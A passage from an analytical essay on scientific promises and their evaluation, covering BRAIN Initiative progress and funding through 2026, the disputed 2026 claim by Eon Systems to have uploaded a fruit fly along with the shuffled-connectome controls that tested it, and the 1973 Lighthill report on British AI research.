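Most of this progress was in measuring genes, although the original plan had called for defining cells by their genes, shape, connections and electrical behaviour together. The reviewers warned that gene activity could not yet stand in for the other properties, because some cells with similar gene activity send their axons to different places. The same problem arose with IBM's simulations, where the number that was easiest to increase was only part of what mattered, but in this case the reviewers pointed it out themselves.

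They also reported, under the heading "Goals unmet", that researchers still lacked good tools for targeting particular cell types in humans and other primates. Even in mice, many tools were less precise than hoped. The Allen Institute for Brain Science had bred many mouse strains in which a genetic switch works only in certain cells of the visual cortex, but each strain typically marked several cell types instead of one.

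The census continued to advance after the review. In December 2023, researchers published an atlas of the whole mouse brain that sorts its cells into about 5,300 groups, mainly by gene activity. The network responsible had aimed to finish a comprehensive atlas by 2021, so the result came about two years late. The planners of 2014 had expected it only as a first draft.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

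The initiative's budget has fallen sharply since 2023. Congress sets the regular part each year, while the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 fixed the yearly amounts of a supplement in advance. The figures in the table are in millions of dollars and come from NIH's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, from the Society for Neuroscience (SfN, 2026).

| Fiscal year | Regular money | Supplement | Total |
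|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

Neither the fall in funding nor the recovery in 2026 was a judgment on the research. When the supplement jumped in 2023, Congress cut the regular money by about half, and it did not restore that money when the supplement shrank again on schedule. Most of the 2026 increase was a scheduled rise in the supplement, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Congress added only $4 million of regular money.

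The cuts affected the research. In IOCDF's *FY26 BRAIN Sign On Letter* (2025), supporters told Congress that 50% of proposals received funding in 2024 and predicted that less than 20% would in 2025. The BRAIN Initiative will lose $195 million when the supplement ends after fiscal year 2026. In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for the following year, enough to make up for the loss, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*.

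### Can a programme that promises tools fail?

A sceptic could argue that the BRAIN Initiative looks better than the Human Brain Project only because it promised so little that anyone could test. With more than 550 projects, some were bound to produce a useful tool. NIH's plan said that researchers were not expected to reach every milestone on time, and that future leaders might replace some of the milestones. The two chairs of the group that wrote the plan committed themselves a little further. They said the deliverables should be achievable within ten years and described only the milestones as aspirational, according to SfN's *NIH Seeks $4.5 Billion Over 10 Years for BRAIN Initiative* (2014).

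The 2019 review partly supports the sceptic. Its summary rates none of the seven areas poorly. In the two areas closest to the initiative's main purpose, studying humans and combining all the methods, NIH's reviewers mostly described the progress they expected in the programme's second half. They also recommended that the programme stay on its "productive path".

The objection is generally wrong, however, because a tool can fail in ways that outsiders can detect. For example, researchers wanted each mouse strain to mark one type of cell, and any laboratory with the mice and the right equipment can examine the brain tissue and count the cell types marked. The reviewers could report a failure because the plan had specified what the tools should do, whereas the Human Brain Project's slides had not specified what its "working simulation of the brain" should do.

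The objection applies much more strongly to the larger promise. Researchers may deliver every tool on the list and still not understand how the brain produces thought, and neither the plan nor the review defines how much understanding would be enough. John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative, told Scientific American that big science "is not always about moonshots", especially when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain. That is a fair defence of building tools first, as long as nobody later presents the tools as proof that researchers understand the brain.

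A list of successful tools cannot show that a large programme was the best use of the money. Evaluators would also need something like a control model, such as a comparison with similar sums spent on ordinary grants. Neither the European panel nor the American reviewers attempted one. Such a comparison would be difficult because the same laboratories often receive both kinds of funding. Without one, it is hard to tell from the Human Brain Project's thousands of publications whether Europe needed a flagship to produce them.

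The initiative's latest plan, NIH's *Inventing the Future* (2025), covers the next ten years and may be harder to check than its first. The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding* reports that the plan grew out of an internal survey of about 100 researchers who work for the initiative in some capacity. Outside neuroscientists had chaired the groups behind both earlier reports. Ngai asked the researchers to "dream big" and then asked outsiders to comment on the compiled answers. The four priorities are to connect the initiative's databases, develop treatments aimed at particular brain circuits, transfer findings from animals to humans, and combine neuroscience with AI.

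Joshua Sanes and Eve Marder, who both helped write the 2014 plan, doubted that researchers could carry out a ten-year programme amid cancelled grants and the loss of scientific leaders at NIH. J. Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University, found the goals reasonable but thought the road map was vague about how to reach them, saying, "It doesn't give you something to argue with."

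## The fruit fly said to have been uploaded in 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a small company in San Francisco, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its evidence was a short film of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating, beside a display of flickering neurons. Eon had connected a published model of a fly's brain to a published model of a fly's body. Neuroscientists objected that this was far from an upload, and that the virtual fly's lifelike movement revealed little about the brain model.

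### Two weeks in March

According to Barrientos's *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body*, Alex Wissner-Gross, one of Eon's founders, released the film on 7 March. On 8 March, Michael Andregg, the chief executive, posted a thread on X. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), he wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" and called it "a real uploaded animal". Further down, he cautioned that Eon could not trace the neurons that drive the fly's muscles, because nobody had scanned its body, and that the virtual fly could not form long-term memories.

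Millions of people saw the posts, and some news sites repeated them uncritically. Futurism wrote that the company had simulated an adult fly's brain and let it roam in a virtual world.

On 10 March, Eon Systems published a technical description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It describes the fly as a work in progress built from other people's models and never calls it an upload. As with IBM's cat-scale simulation in 2009, the careful account appeared beside a much bolder headline. Andregg told The Verge, for *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), that he stood by the headline.

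Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, was one of the sharpest critics. He wrote that he had privately urged the company not to say it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment. Hayworth hopes that people will one day upload human brains, so he had no reason to belittle a real advance towards that goal. He later accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory" from fly researchers. That is a judgement about motives, which the film can neither confirm nor refute.

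About two weeks after the announcement, a University of Washington group posted an experiment in response. They had attached a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body, and the fly walked.

### How the virtual fly worked

Eon's system runs in a four-step loop. First, when the fly's leg touches sugar in the virtual world, for example, or dust collects on its antennae, the software activates the sensory neurons that would respond in a living fly.

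Second, the brain model calculates the resulting neural activity over the next 15 milliseconds. It has about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and roughly 50 million synapses, wired according to the fly connectome of 2024. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, published the model with colleagues that year. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the model involves few choices. Every neuron has the same electrical properties, and the strength of each connection is the number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which Shiu and colleagues found by trial and error. Each neuron excites or inhibits others according to its predicted chemical transmitter.

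Third, the software reads the activity of a few output neurons that Eon picked by hand. Most are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. The software turns their activity into simple commands such as "faster" or "left".

Fourth, the body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds. The body is NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints. It is based on an X-ray scan and runs in software that simulates forces and contact. The body's movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again. Eon warns that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

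| Behaviour | Signal from the brain model | What the rest of the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | The neuron type oDN1 set the forward speed | A controller trained to imitate real flies moved the six legs |
| Turning | DNa01 and DNa02 set the direction | The same controller adjusted the steps |
| Grooming | Descending neurons linked to the antennae started it | A controller moved the forelegs |
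| Feeding | MN9, a motor neuron, started it | The body model extended the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart |
| Escape | Some neurons responded in tests without a body | Nothing, because Eon had not connected this behaviour |

Eon's brain model influenced when the fly groomed or ate, how fast it walked and which way it turned. It did not control the order of the fly's leg movements, its joint angles or its balance. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon's model has none of them. Eon also used only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons in a living fly.

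Eon Systems compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which allow someone to predict the car's path without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also shows why a video of the fly's body moving is poor evidence about its simulated brain. Eon also had to decide how strongly each neuron should affect the body, and admits that these strengths were "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand".

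The fly's vision came from a second brain model, published by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues in 2024. Eon fed its activity into the main model but calls the result "somewhat 'decorative'", because it had little effect on what the fly did. The glowing neural activity in the film also came from this second model, according to the Carboncopies Foundation, so the part that looked most like a working brain had almost no influence on the fly shown next to it. Andregg nevertheless told The Verge that the team thought the fly was conscious "in a limited sense" and could "smell, see, taste".

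Eon also notes that the model has no hunger, hormones or learning, all of which change how a living fly responds to the same stimulus. The company writes that its results do not yet prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. In his thread, by contrast, Andregg had taken the 91% figure as a sign of how much information the wiring holds.

### What the film could and could not show

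A programmer could replace the brain model with three rules that make the fly groom when there is dust on its antennae, eat when a leg touches food, and otherwise walk, turning towards the stronger taste. With the same body and trained controllers, this script could produce a similar film. The developers of NeuroMechFly had already filmed their virtual fly performing comparable tasks without a connectome.

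The scene also made the test easier, because the fly met the dust and the food one after the other. As the Carboncopies Foundation points out, there may have been only one sensible action at each moment. A fly that was both hungry and under threat would have been a harder test, because the brain model would have had to select between two conflicting responses.

A ratio of two probabilities expresses how much the film should change anyone's opinion:

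P(film, if the brain model is faithful) / P(film, if the brain model is wrong or a script)

If the film is equally likely whether the brain model is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the film is no evidence for the model, however realistic it looks. A behaviour that wrong models rarely produce would give a much larger ratio.

The brain model still has value. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues used it without a virtual body to predict which neurons respond to taste and which drive feeding, and compared the predictions with experiments. Joining the parts in a loop was useful engineering, but it added little to what was already known about the brain.

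The 91% figure is the only measurement in Andregg's thread, and he does not explain it. Readers would need to know which behaviours Eon counted, how many times it tested them, which living flies it used for comparison and what it accepted as a match. Alexander Bates, a neurobiologist at Harvard Medical School, told The Verge that the technical description did not explain the figure either. He also noted that the fly does not fly. In December 2026, Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* still repeated the figure, reporting that the neurons made the body "walk and groom at 91% behavior accuracy", which ties it to two behaviours that Andregg had not named.

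The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had released the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body, which was the new part. Outsiders could test Shiu's brain model, and some have, but without the connection code they could not swap in a random network and see whether the simulated fly still found its food.

Eon's announcement also forecast that the company would emulate a mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, within two years. It would first need a complete mouse connectome, which nobody has yet made. Andregg told Mindplex that scanning was "a known engineering problem" and that modelling the neurons was the biggest uncertainty. If so, the fly was a poor basis for the forecast, because its simulated neurons were all alike.

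### A worm's brain in a fly's body

For *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bing Wen Brunton and three colleagues at the University of Washington built a model they knew to be absurd and trained it to walk. Its brain was the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The researchers set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and the neurotransmitter, much as Shiu and colleagues had done for the fly, and never adjusted it afterwards.

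The body was a virtual fly with 42 actuators, the motors that turn its leg joints, and 148 sensors for the angles and movements of its legs and body. Brunton and colleagues connected the sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a signal from the fly's knee might reach a neuron that a worm uses to detect chemicals.

The only part that learned was a decoder, an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. It compressed the worm's activity into 16 numbers and turned them into forces at the joints. The researchers trained it by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the legs followed the recorded movements of real flies.

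The trained sphinx walked with very realistic joint angles and leg coordination. Worms have no legs and move by bending their bodies. A fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total, so the worm's wiring cannot contain a plan for walking like a fly, and the training supplied whatever the wiring lacked.

Lifelike behaviour therefore does not show that a brain model is faithful. Brunton and colleagues needed only one model with the wrong brain and the right behaviour to establish this. They did not show that every model of this kind is wrong, or that Eon's was.

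The group had its own interests in the matter. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon approached Brunton and her colleague John Tuthill about a collaboration in early 2025, but none followed. The group started on the sphinx in December, before the announcement, and hurried to finish it afterwards. Brunton and Tuthill study how flies move, and both helped to develop a rival kind of model, a simulation of the nerve cord. Three of the sphinx's four authors worked on that simulation. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, used it to find a circuit of three neurons that can generate a rhythm for the legs. These interests are a reason to look closely at the group's argument, as with Markram's letter about IBM, but the sphinx's code is public, so anyone who doubts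 the result can run it.

Its design differs from Eon's in a way that matters. The sphinx's decoder learned to turn whatever the worm's neurons did into good steps, so it could compensate for a wrong brain. Eon's controllers had learned to walk without any brain attached, and Eon set the link from brain to body by hand. (The Transmitter writes that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon's own description mentions imitation learning for the controllers and hand-picked values for the link.)

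Eon's brain model never had to supply a signal for each leg, so it had less to do than the worm's. But Eon had no trained decoder to correct a wrong choice of behaviour. If the brain model had failed to activate the grooming neurons when dust arrived, the fly would not have groomed. The sphinx is therefore a strong reason to distrust the walk in Eon's film, but a weaker reason to distrust the moments when the fly began to groom or eat.

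### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife published the sphinx paper unrevised with three anonymous reviews. All three reviewers supported the warning, and one called Eon's talk of uploading deceptive. They also found that the paper had some of the faults it criticised.

Brunton and colleagues assert that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's connectome, because all the learning took place in the decoder. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The first reviewer asked them to try a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system in place of the worm's connectome, the same controls that critics wanted from Eon. Without these controls, the paper shows that the wrong animal's connectome can produce walking, but not how little the connectome contributes.

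The same reviewer thought Eon had given its critics an "undefined target". Eon had released no paper and no code for the full system, so Brunton and colleagues had to choose their own task, model and training method. If Eon replies that its fly works differently, they cannot check. Secrecy makes a claim harder to refute or believe, and the burden of proof should fall on the company that kept the details private. The reviewer added that the warning applies equally to academic models that rely on reinforcement learning, which the paper had mentioned only as background.

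Another objection is that walking may be an easy case, because it is rhythmic and many kinds of network produce rhythms. The worm also moves rhythmically, bending from side to side, so the second reviewer suspected that the decoder was using something biologically meaningful. The third reviewer expected the worm's connectome to do much worse at visual navigation or at tracking which way the animal faces.

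The third reviewer also asked how the group would have recognised a meaningless model if they had not built one on purpose. If they had used a fly's brain, connected the senses correctly and trained the same decoder, the walk would have looked equally good, and they could not have told from the paper whether to believe the result.

### Shuffled wiring

Later in 2026 several groups ran the missing controls, some of them on a better map. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the complete connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google and the Janelia research campus in Virginia announced on 3 September. Eon's model lacked the nerve cord. Within days people had posted videos of virtual flies that traded cryptocurrency or played video games. Mineault found that most of those whose code he could inspect did not run a full loop from the senses to movement.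 The developer of a fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber acknowledged that it had learned only one song and could not play others.

In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this map and an earlier map of another male to model the circuits that move the legs. Without any training, they stimulated two descending neurons that start forward walking and read the result directly from the motor neurons. For comparison, they built rewired networks that kept more and more of the real structure, from the total number of connections up to the number between particular groups of neurons. They also set their criteria for success before seeing the results, which the Blue Brain team had not done.

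Guan and colleagues measured rhythm and coordination separately. Most joints have muscles that bend them and muscles that straighten them, and in a normal step the two take turns. The score for coordination is the average over all such pairs of

S = −(correlation between the activity of the two muscle groups)

with pairs that are barely active counted as zero. S is positive when the groups alternate and negative when they pull at the same time.

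The reviewers' suspicion about rhythm was right. On the newer map, 19 of 40 rewired networks could produce a stronger rhythm than the real wiring. But the real wiring scored 0.31 for coordination on that map, and no rewired network scored above 0.15. On the earlier map, the real wiring scored 0.17 and the best rewired network 0.08, a smaller gap that met only a weaker version of the criterion. Rhythmic leg movement in a model is therefore no evidence that its wiring is right, but alternation between opposing muscles may be.

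In a second study, *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) put whole nervous systems into virtual bodies. He simulated one female and one male connectome, each with about 160,000 neurons, using the same simple neuron model as Shiu and colleagues. He first reproduced one of their results on the original brain map. When sugar stimulated the taste neurons, the motor neuron MN9 fired 66.5 times a second, compared with 67.0 in the published model.

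Sugar made the virtual fly extend its proboscis in every run with either connectome. When he shuffled connections across the whole nervous system, or within broad classes of neuron, MN9 stopped firing. When he exchanged connections only among neurons of the same type, it kept firing. Feeding therefore depends on which types of neuron connect to each other, but not on which individual neurons of those types do. The legs also resisted when he pushed them, as a living fly's do. But neither fly could walk on six legs. Both took some steps, failed to coordinate them and tipped over.

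These results help to show which behaviours in Eon's film depended on the wiring. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that any random network might generate a walking fly if it were attached to the body the way Eon did it. That is probably true of the walking, which needs only a command to go. But a random network would probably not have started to feed on contact with sugar, since MN9 stays silent in a thoroughly shuffled network. The feeding in the film may well have been a real effect of the wiring, and Eon could have shown this by running a shuffled brain alongside the real one.

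Controls can also mislead, even when they give the ideal result. Another group had reported a virtual fly that navigated by smell with the real wiring and failed with rewired networks. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system and traced the navigation to a rule that the group had written by hand. The brain model supplied the rule with one number, a measure of how attractive the smell was. Rewiring distorted this number, so the fly could no longer navigate, even though the real wiring had never computed its route.

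Muñoz Arias usually compared the real network with only five shuffled ones. Even if the wiring made no difference, the real network would have the highest or lowest of the six scores one time in three. He therefore treats one such result as an indication and looks for agreement between several tests.

The two studies partly disagree about rhythm. In *The cyborg fly*, the rhythm weakened or vanished under some kinds of shuffling, while Guan and colleagues found it in almost every network. One likely reason is that Guan and colleagues searched 132 settings for every network, real or rewired, and used the best for each. Muñoz Arias kept the settings that suited the real network, so a shuffled network may have failed only because its settings were not tuned for it.

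### Whether uploading comes in degrees

Andregg answered his critics by defining uploading more broadly. "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept," he told The Verge. He described different levels of upload and called the fly a minimum viable product, a start-up term for the simplest version that works. He conceded that it was not a perfect replica and said Eon had never claimed it was.

He has a point about fidelity, since a model can reproduce more or less of a brain. Even Sandberg and Bostrom, whose definitions most of the field uses, list several levels of success. (Sandberg also advises Eon.) But "We've uploaded a fruit fly" does not specify a level, and most readers probably took it to mean that the upload was complete.

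Critics mainly answer that his definition is too broad. If any working model with some real wiring is a partial upload, then Shiu's brain model was one in 2024, before Eon gave it a body, and so are many other models in neuroscience. The word "upload" would then no longer describe what Eon had added, and the field would have no name for its actual goal.

An upload is supposed to carry over an individual, and Eon offered no evidence that its model did. The body came from a different fly, and the vision model was a general template of a fly's visual system. Making the model's neurons identical removed differences that the original animal may have had. A direct test would be to teach a living fly something difficult, scan its brain and see whether the model behaves as if it had learned the same thing. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objected even to the phrase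 "uploaded animal", because a brain emulation does not include the rest of the animal.

Shiu, whose model Eon used, took a position between Andregg and the critics. He told The Transmitter it was fair to say that the fly was "not a full blown copy", and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". He added that Eon had partly wanted to show that the subject was exciting and no longer science fiction.

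The term "digital twin" may also be an overstatement, but the dispute would matter less if researchers agreed on a test. Eon said in March that it was drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation or upload is, and invited comments. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues had suggested testing whether an emulation predicts the activity of neurons, behaves realistically in a body, and responds correctly when researchers switch particular neurons on or off. The sphinx would pass a behavior test based on walking but fail the other two tests. The Carboncopies Foundation would also check whether the virtual fly has a real fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons whose activity shifts as the animal turns.

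A study of that compass illustrates why tests should examine a model's internal activity as well as its performance. In a pilot experiment, *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compared trained networks that had the real wiring with networks in which 70% of the connections had been moved. The shuffled networks remembered a direction over 40 time steps as well as the real ones did, which counts against the reviewer's expectation that such a task would be harder to fake. But all four networks with the real wiring that trained successfully represented direction as a ring, while none of the 12 shuffled controls did, including some with milder shuffling.

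In November 2026 researchers from Janelia presented a virtual fly and said they had begun to test its neural activity. They had linked each of its 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that control it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the matching sensory neurons. When they prompted the fly to turn left or right, a group of its descending neurons produced activity similar to that of living flies making the same turns, according to 许 (2026) in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a report for China Science Daily. The researchers had not yet released the model, so other laboratories could not try it with shuffled wiring.

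## The Lighthill report of 1973 and British AI research

The Lighthill report, written by the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill, reviewed artificial intelligence research. Britain's Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of university science, published it in 1973. Lighthill concluded that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and he doubted that it was a coherent field. British AI then lost much of its support for almost a decade. Most of his criticisms of existing programs were right, but researchers later solved several problems that he had considered hopeless.

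### The early forecasts

AI researchers had made predictions that left them open to criticism. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two American pioneers of the field, predicted in the journal Operations Research that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In a 1965 book on automation, Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Neither prediction came true in the time given.

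John McCarthy of Stanford University, who had named the field, thought some of the bad forecasts came from researchers' belief in general problem-solving schemes. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he writes that every so often someone invents a scheme that is supposed to solve any problem once it has the relevant facts. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver was one. If it had worked as its inventors believed, their predictions might have come true.

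Researchers were still making such forecasts in 1972. Lighthill mentions letters from "able and respected scientists" who thought that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, or that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He does not name them, so readers could not ask them for their reasons.

### Why the council chose an outsider

The Science Research Council (SRC) was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Edinburgh, one of the two main British centres along with Sussex, also wanted an expensive American computer, the DEC-10. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an independent opinion. Lighthill, best known for his work on fluid dynamics, had never worked in AI and so had no grants in it to protect, unlike the neuroscientists who planned the BRAIN Initiative in their own field.

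Lighthill may have been less independent than he looked. According to Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, the Science Research Council already feared that AI was not producing results and seems to have worried about the cost of American computers. Bushell also cites research by the historian Jon Agar showing that Lighthill received fairly strong guidance about what he was expected to find.

Lighthill spent two months reading, corresponding and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with four replies, now available online as *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He called the survey a "highly personal view", meant to supplement the council's specialist reports. He cited very few papers, and the published version omits his comments on particular British projects, so outsiders could not check those comments.

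Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans. Lighthill's list of about 50 people includes McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, but Michie said they were there only because Lighthill had read their work. Michie also implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its experimental robots.

### Categories A, B and C

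Lighthill divided AI by its purpose.

| Category | Examples | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Recognising speech, translating, proving theorems, assembling products | Some respectable results, well below expectations |
| B: building robots | Machines with a camera and a hand; programs that play chess or stack imaginary blocks | Deeply disappointing, and no real link between A and C |
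| C: computer-based study of the nervous system | Models of brain circuits, memory and language | Some respectable results, mainly useful to psychology |

Lighthill judged category A by the standards of ordinary engineering. An automatic landing system built with conventional methods already outperformed human pilots, and the regulator had demanded a failure rate below one in ten million. AI had nothing comparable, and its successes depended on large amounts of knowledge about one narrow subject. Dendral, for example, could work out the likely structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements because its makers had studied such measurements in great detail.

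In category B, 25 years of work had produced chess programs that played, at best, like experienced amateurs. Lighthill admired a program by Terry Winograd that obeyed typed English instructions about blocks on an imaginary table. But the program needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about a tiny world, and he expected its method to fail in a bigger one.

Lighthill's categories were unfair to B because its successes could be counted under A or C, while its failures would still be counted under B. He thought the main justification for B was what it contributed to A and C, yet he credited Winograd's program mostly to C and predicted that successful robots would become part of A or C.

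### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill blamed many of the disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. If a program has n choices at each step, there are nʳ possible sequences of r steps. The table shows how long a computer would need to try them all at a million sequences per second, a generous assumption for 1973.

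| Steps | Time with 10 choices per step | Time with 3 choices per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 seconds | Less than a millisecond |
| 10 | 2.8 hours | 0.06 seconds |
| 15 | 32 years | 14 seconds |
| 20 | 3.2 million years | 58 minutes |

A program that can solve a five-step puzzle almost instantly may thus be useless for a similar puzzle with 15 steps. Faster hardware helps little, because with ten choices per step, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time.

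The last column shows the effect of a heuristic, a rule of thumb that here discards seven of the ten choices. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but pointed out that people had to supply them. In chess, he wrote, "The intelligence contribution is human", while the computer contributed speed and reliability. He also expected heuristic programs to fail because of the combinatorial explosion once they needed knowledge of a much wider world.

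The arithmetic is correct for a program that tries every sequence. Whether it also rules out general intelligence depends on how good heuristics can become and whether people or machines can find them, which nobody knew in 1973.

### The published replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that the B in Lighthill's category B should stand for "basic" research. Its aim was to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not they were useful in a factory or occurred in a brain. He called Lighthill's expectation that the combinatorial explosion would defeat large systems "almost an act of faith".

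Sutherland also objected to Lighthill's suggestion that men build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. He replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the value of the work. Like Markram's remarks about IBM's motives, Lighthill's suggestion weakened a case that had better arguments.

Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. Engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics, and aerodynamics, rather than the tunnel, connects aircraft design with the study of birds. He argued that researchers similarly used robots to test a future theory of intelligence, which he admitted was still primitive.

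Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, mostly agreed with Lighthill. Sutherland had credited basic AI with the recent insight that a program must consider a sentence's meaning before it can finish analysing the grammar, but Needham had first met that idea 16 years earlier, when it was already old. However, he warned that it would be "disastrous" to decide either to deny AI all support or to give it privileged access to money, because the label covered too many different activities for one policy.

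The fourth reply came from Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh alongside Michie. He agreed with Lighthill that AI's main value lay in explaining the mind. Bushell places him "firmly on Lighthill's side", but Longuet-Higgins also expressed sympathy for Sutherland's defence of basic research. He had a stake in the dispute, since his group and Michie's had been competing for computer time.

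The council deserves credit for printing objections alongside the report. The European Commission was far more secretive when it reviewed the Human Brain Project four decades later.

### McCarthy and the televised debate

Like Sutherland, McCarthy mainly objected that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's own scientific question. He argued that some features of problem solving depend on the problem, regardless of what is solving it. Chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors", so researchers can learn something from a chess program even if it has no practical use and works nothing like a brain.

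He also corrected Lighthill on the details. Researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and usually reduced it with heuristics. Lighthill had attributed a chess program's skill to the formula that scores each position, but experiments had shown that programs usually lost because they had not examined the right line of play. Conventional systems could land aircraft on a clear runway with radio signals, but landing on an unmarked dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI.

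McCarthy conceded that AI had been only moderately successful, and that much of it suffered from what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new but never explains how the program works or what others can learn from it. He had also bet £250 that a chess program would beat David Levy, a Scottish chess master, by 1978. He lost when Levy beat one of the best programs that year.

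Lighthill debated McCarthy, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory on the BBC at the Royal Institution in London. AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017) dates the debate to June 1973. It was part of a series called *Controversy*, which Cole (2017) describes as a novelty because scientists disagreed face to face and then took questions from the audience.

The programme listing, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, attributes to him a stronger claim than he had made in the survey, because "mirage" implies that the goal can never be achieved. In the survey he had written that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever", which left open that one might eventually be written, and he had declined to speculate about anything after 2000.

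In his debate notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation*, McCarthy (1973) planned to say that 25 years was too soon to declare failure. He also planned to defend chess as AI's equivalent of the fruit fly, a simple subject for experiments, by asking whether Lighthill would "advocate doing genetics on elephants". Afterwards McCarthy (1974) told the producer that the editing had been fair, but he regretted that the BBC had cut his dig at Lighthill for saying that hydrodynamics, Lighthill's own field, was also somewhat played out. McCarthy thought the remark would have helped other scientists judge how much of the pessimism was about AI and how much was about Lighthill.

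### What happened to British AI

An overview published with the online copy of Lighthill's report blames it for a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and funders. The next attempt at a major AI programme began in September 1982. It became part of the Alvey Programme, a £350 million collaboration between universities and industry, which was evaluated from 1983 to 1990, according to the University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018). The government was responding to a large Japanese computing programme, not to any refutation of Lighthill.

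Geoffrey Hinton, later famous for his work on neural networks, was a graduate student at Edinburgh when the report appeared. In an interview (Galanos and Hinton, 2024), he says it "pretty much destroyed AI in Britain". He remembers only one academic post in AI, and a fellow student who had to take a job in psychology instead. But research continued, and Edinburgh eventually got a DEC-10 computer, which researchers there had used by 1977 to build an influential version of the programming language Prolog.

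It is harder to tell how much of the decline Lighthill caused. The council had doubts before it hired him, and the Edinburgh department was already splitting up. Even Sutherland thought much of Britain's basic AI research was about seven years behind America's, and advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once. Lighthill made no costed recommendations and supported categories A and C. The council may have used the report as a respectable reason for something it already wanted to do. To settle the question, historians would have to compare the council's AI grants before and after 1973 with its spending on similar subjects.

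Popular histories often blame the report for a worldwide "AI winter". The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), arguing that the field grew steadily in the 1970s. In his lecture slides, Haigh notes that membership of SIGART, an international society for AI researchers, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. This growth is good evidence against a worldwide collapse, but the figures do not measure how many British researchers lost their funding.

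### Which judgements held up

Lighthill was largely right about the AI systems of 1973, but his predictions were less accurate. The systems worked in small artificial worlds or on narrow subjects, and their makers had promised much more.

| Lighthill's prediction or judgement | Later events |
|---|---|
| No general system that learns and handles a large body of knowledge before 2000 | Correct |
| The 1970s were too early for teaching programs that converse with pupils | Correct |
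| Reading handwriting "appears completely out of reach" | By 1998 neural networks read several million bank cheques a day |
| Machines could learn to recognise only a tiny spoken vocabulary | Phones recognised ordinary speech by 2012 |
| Poor prospects for commercially valuable machine translation | In wide use by the 2010s |

Lighthill gave dates for the two predictions that proved correct but not for the three that failed. On the dated questions, he was much more accurate than the scientists who had written to him with predictions for the 1980s and 2000.

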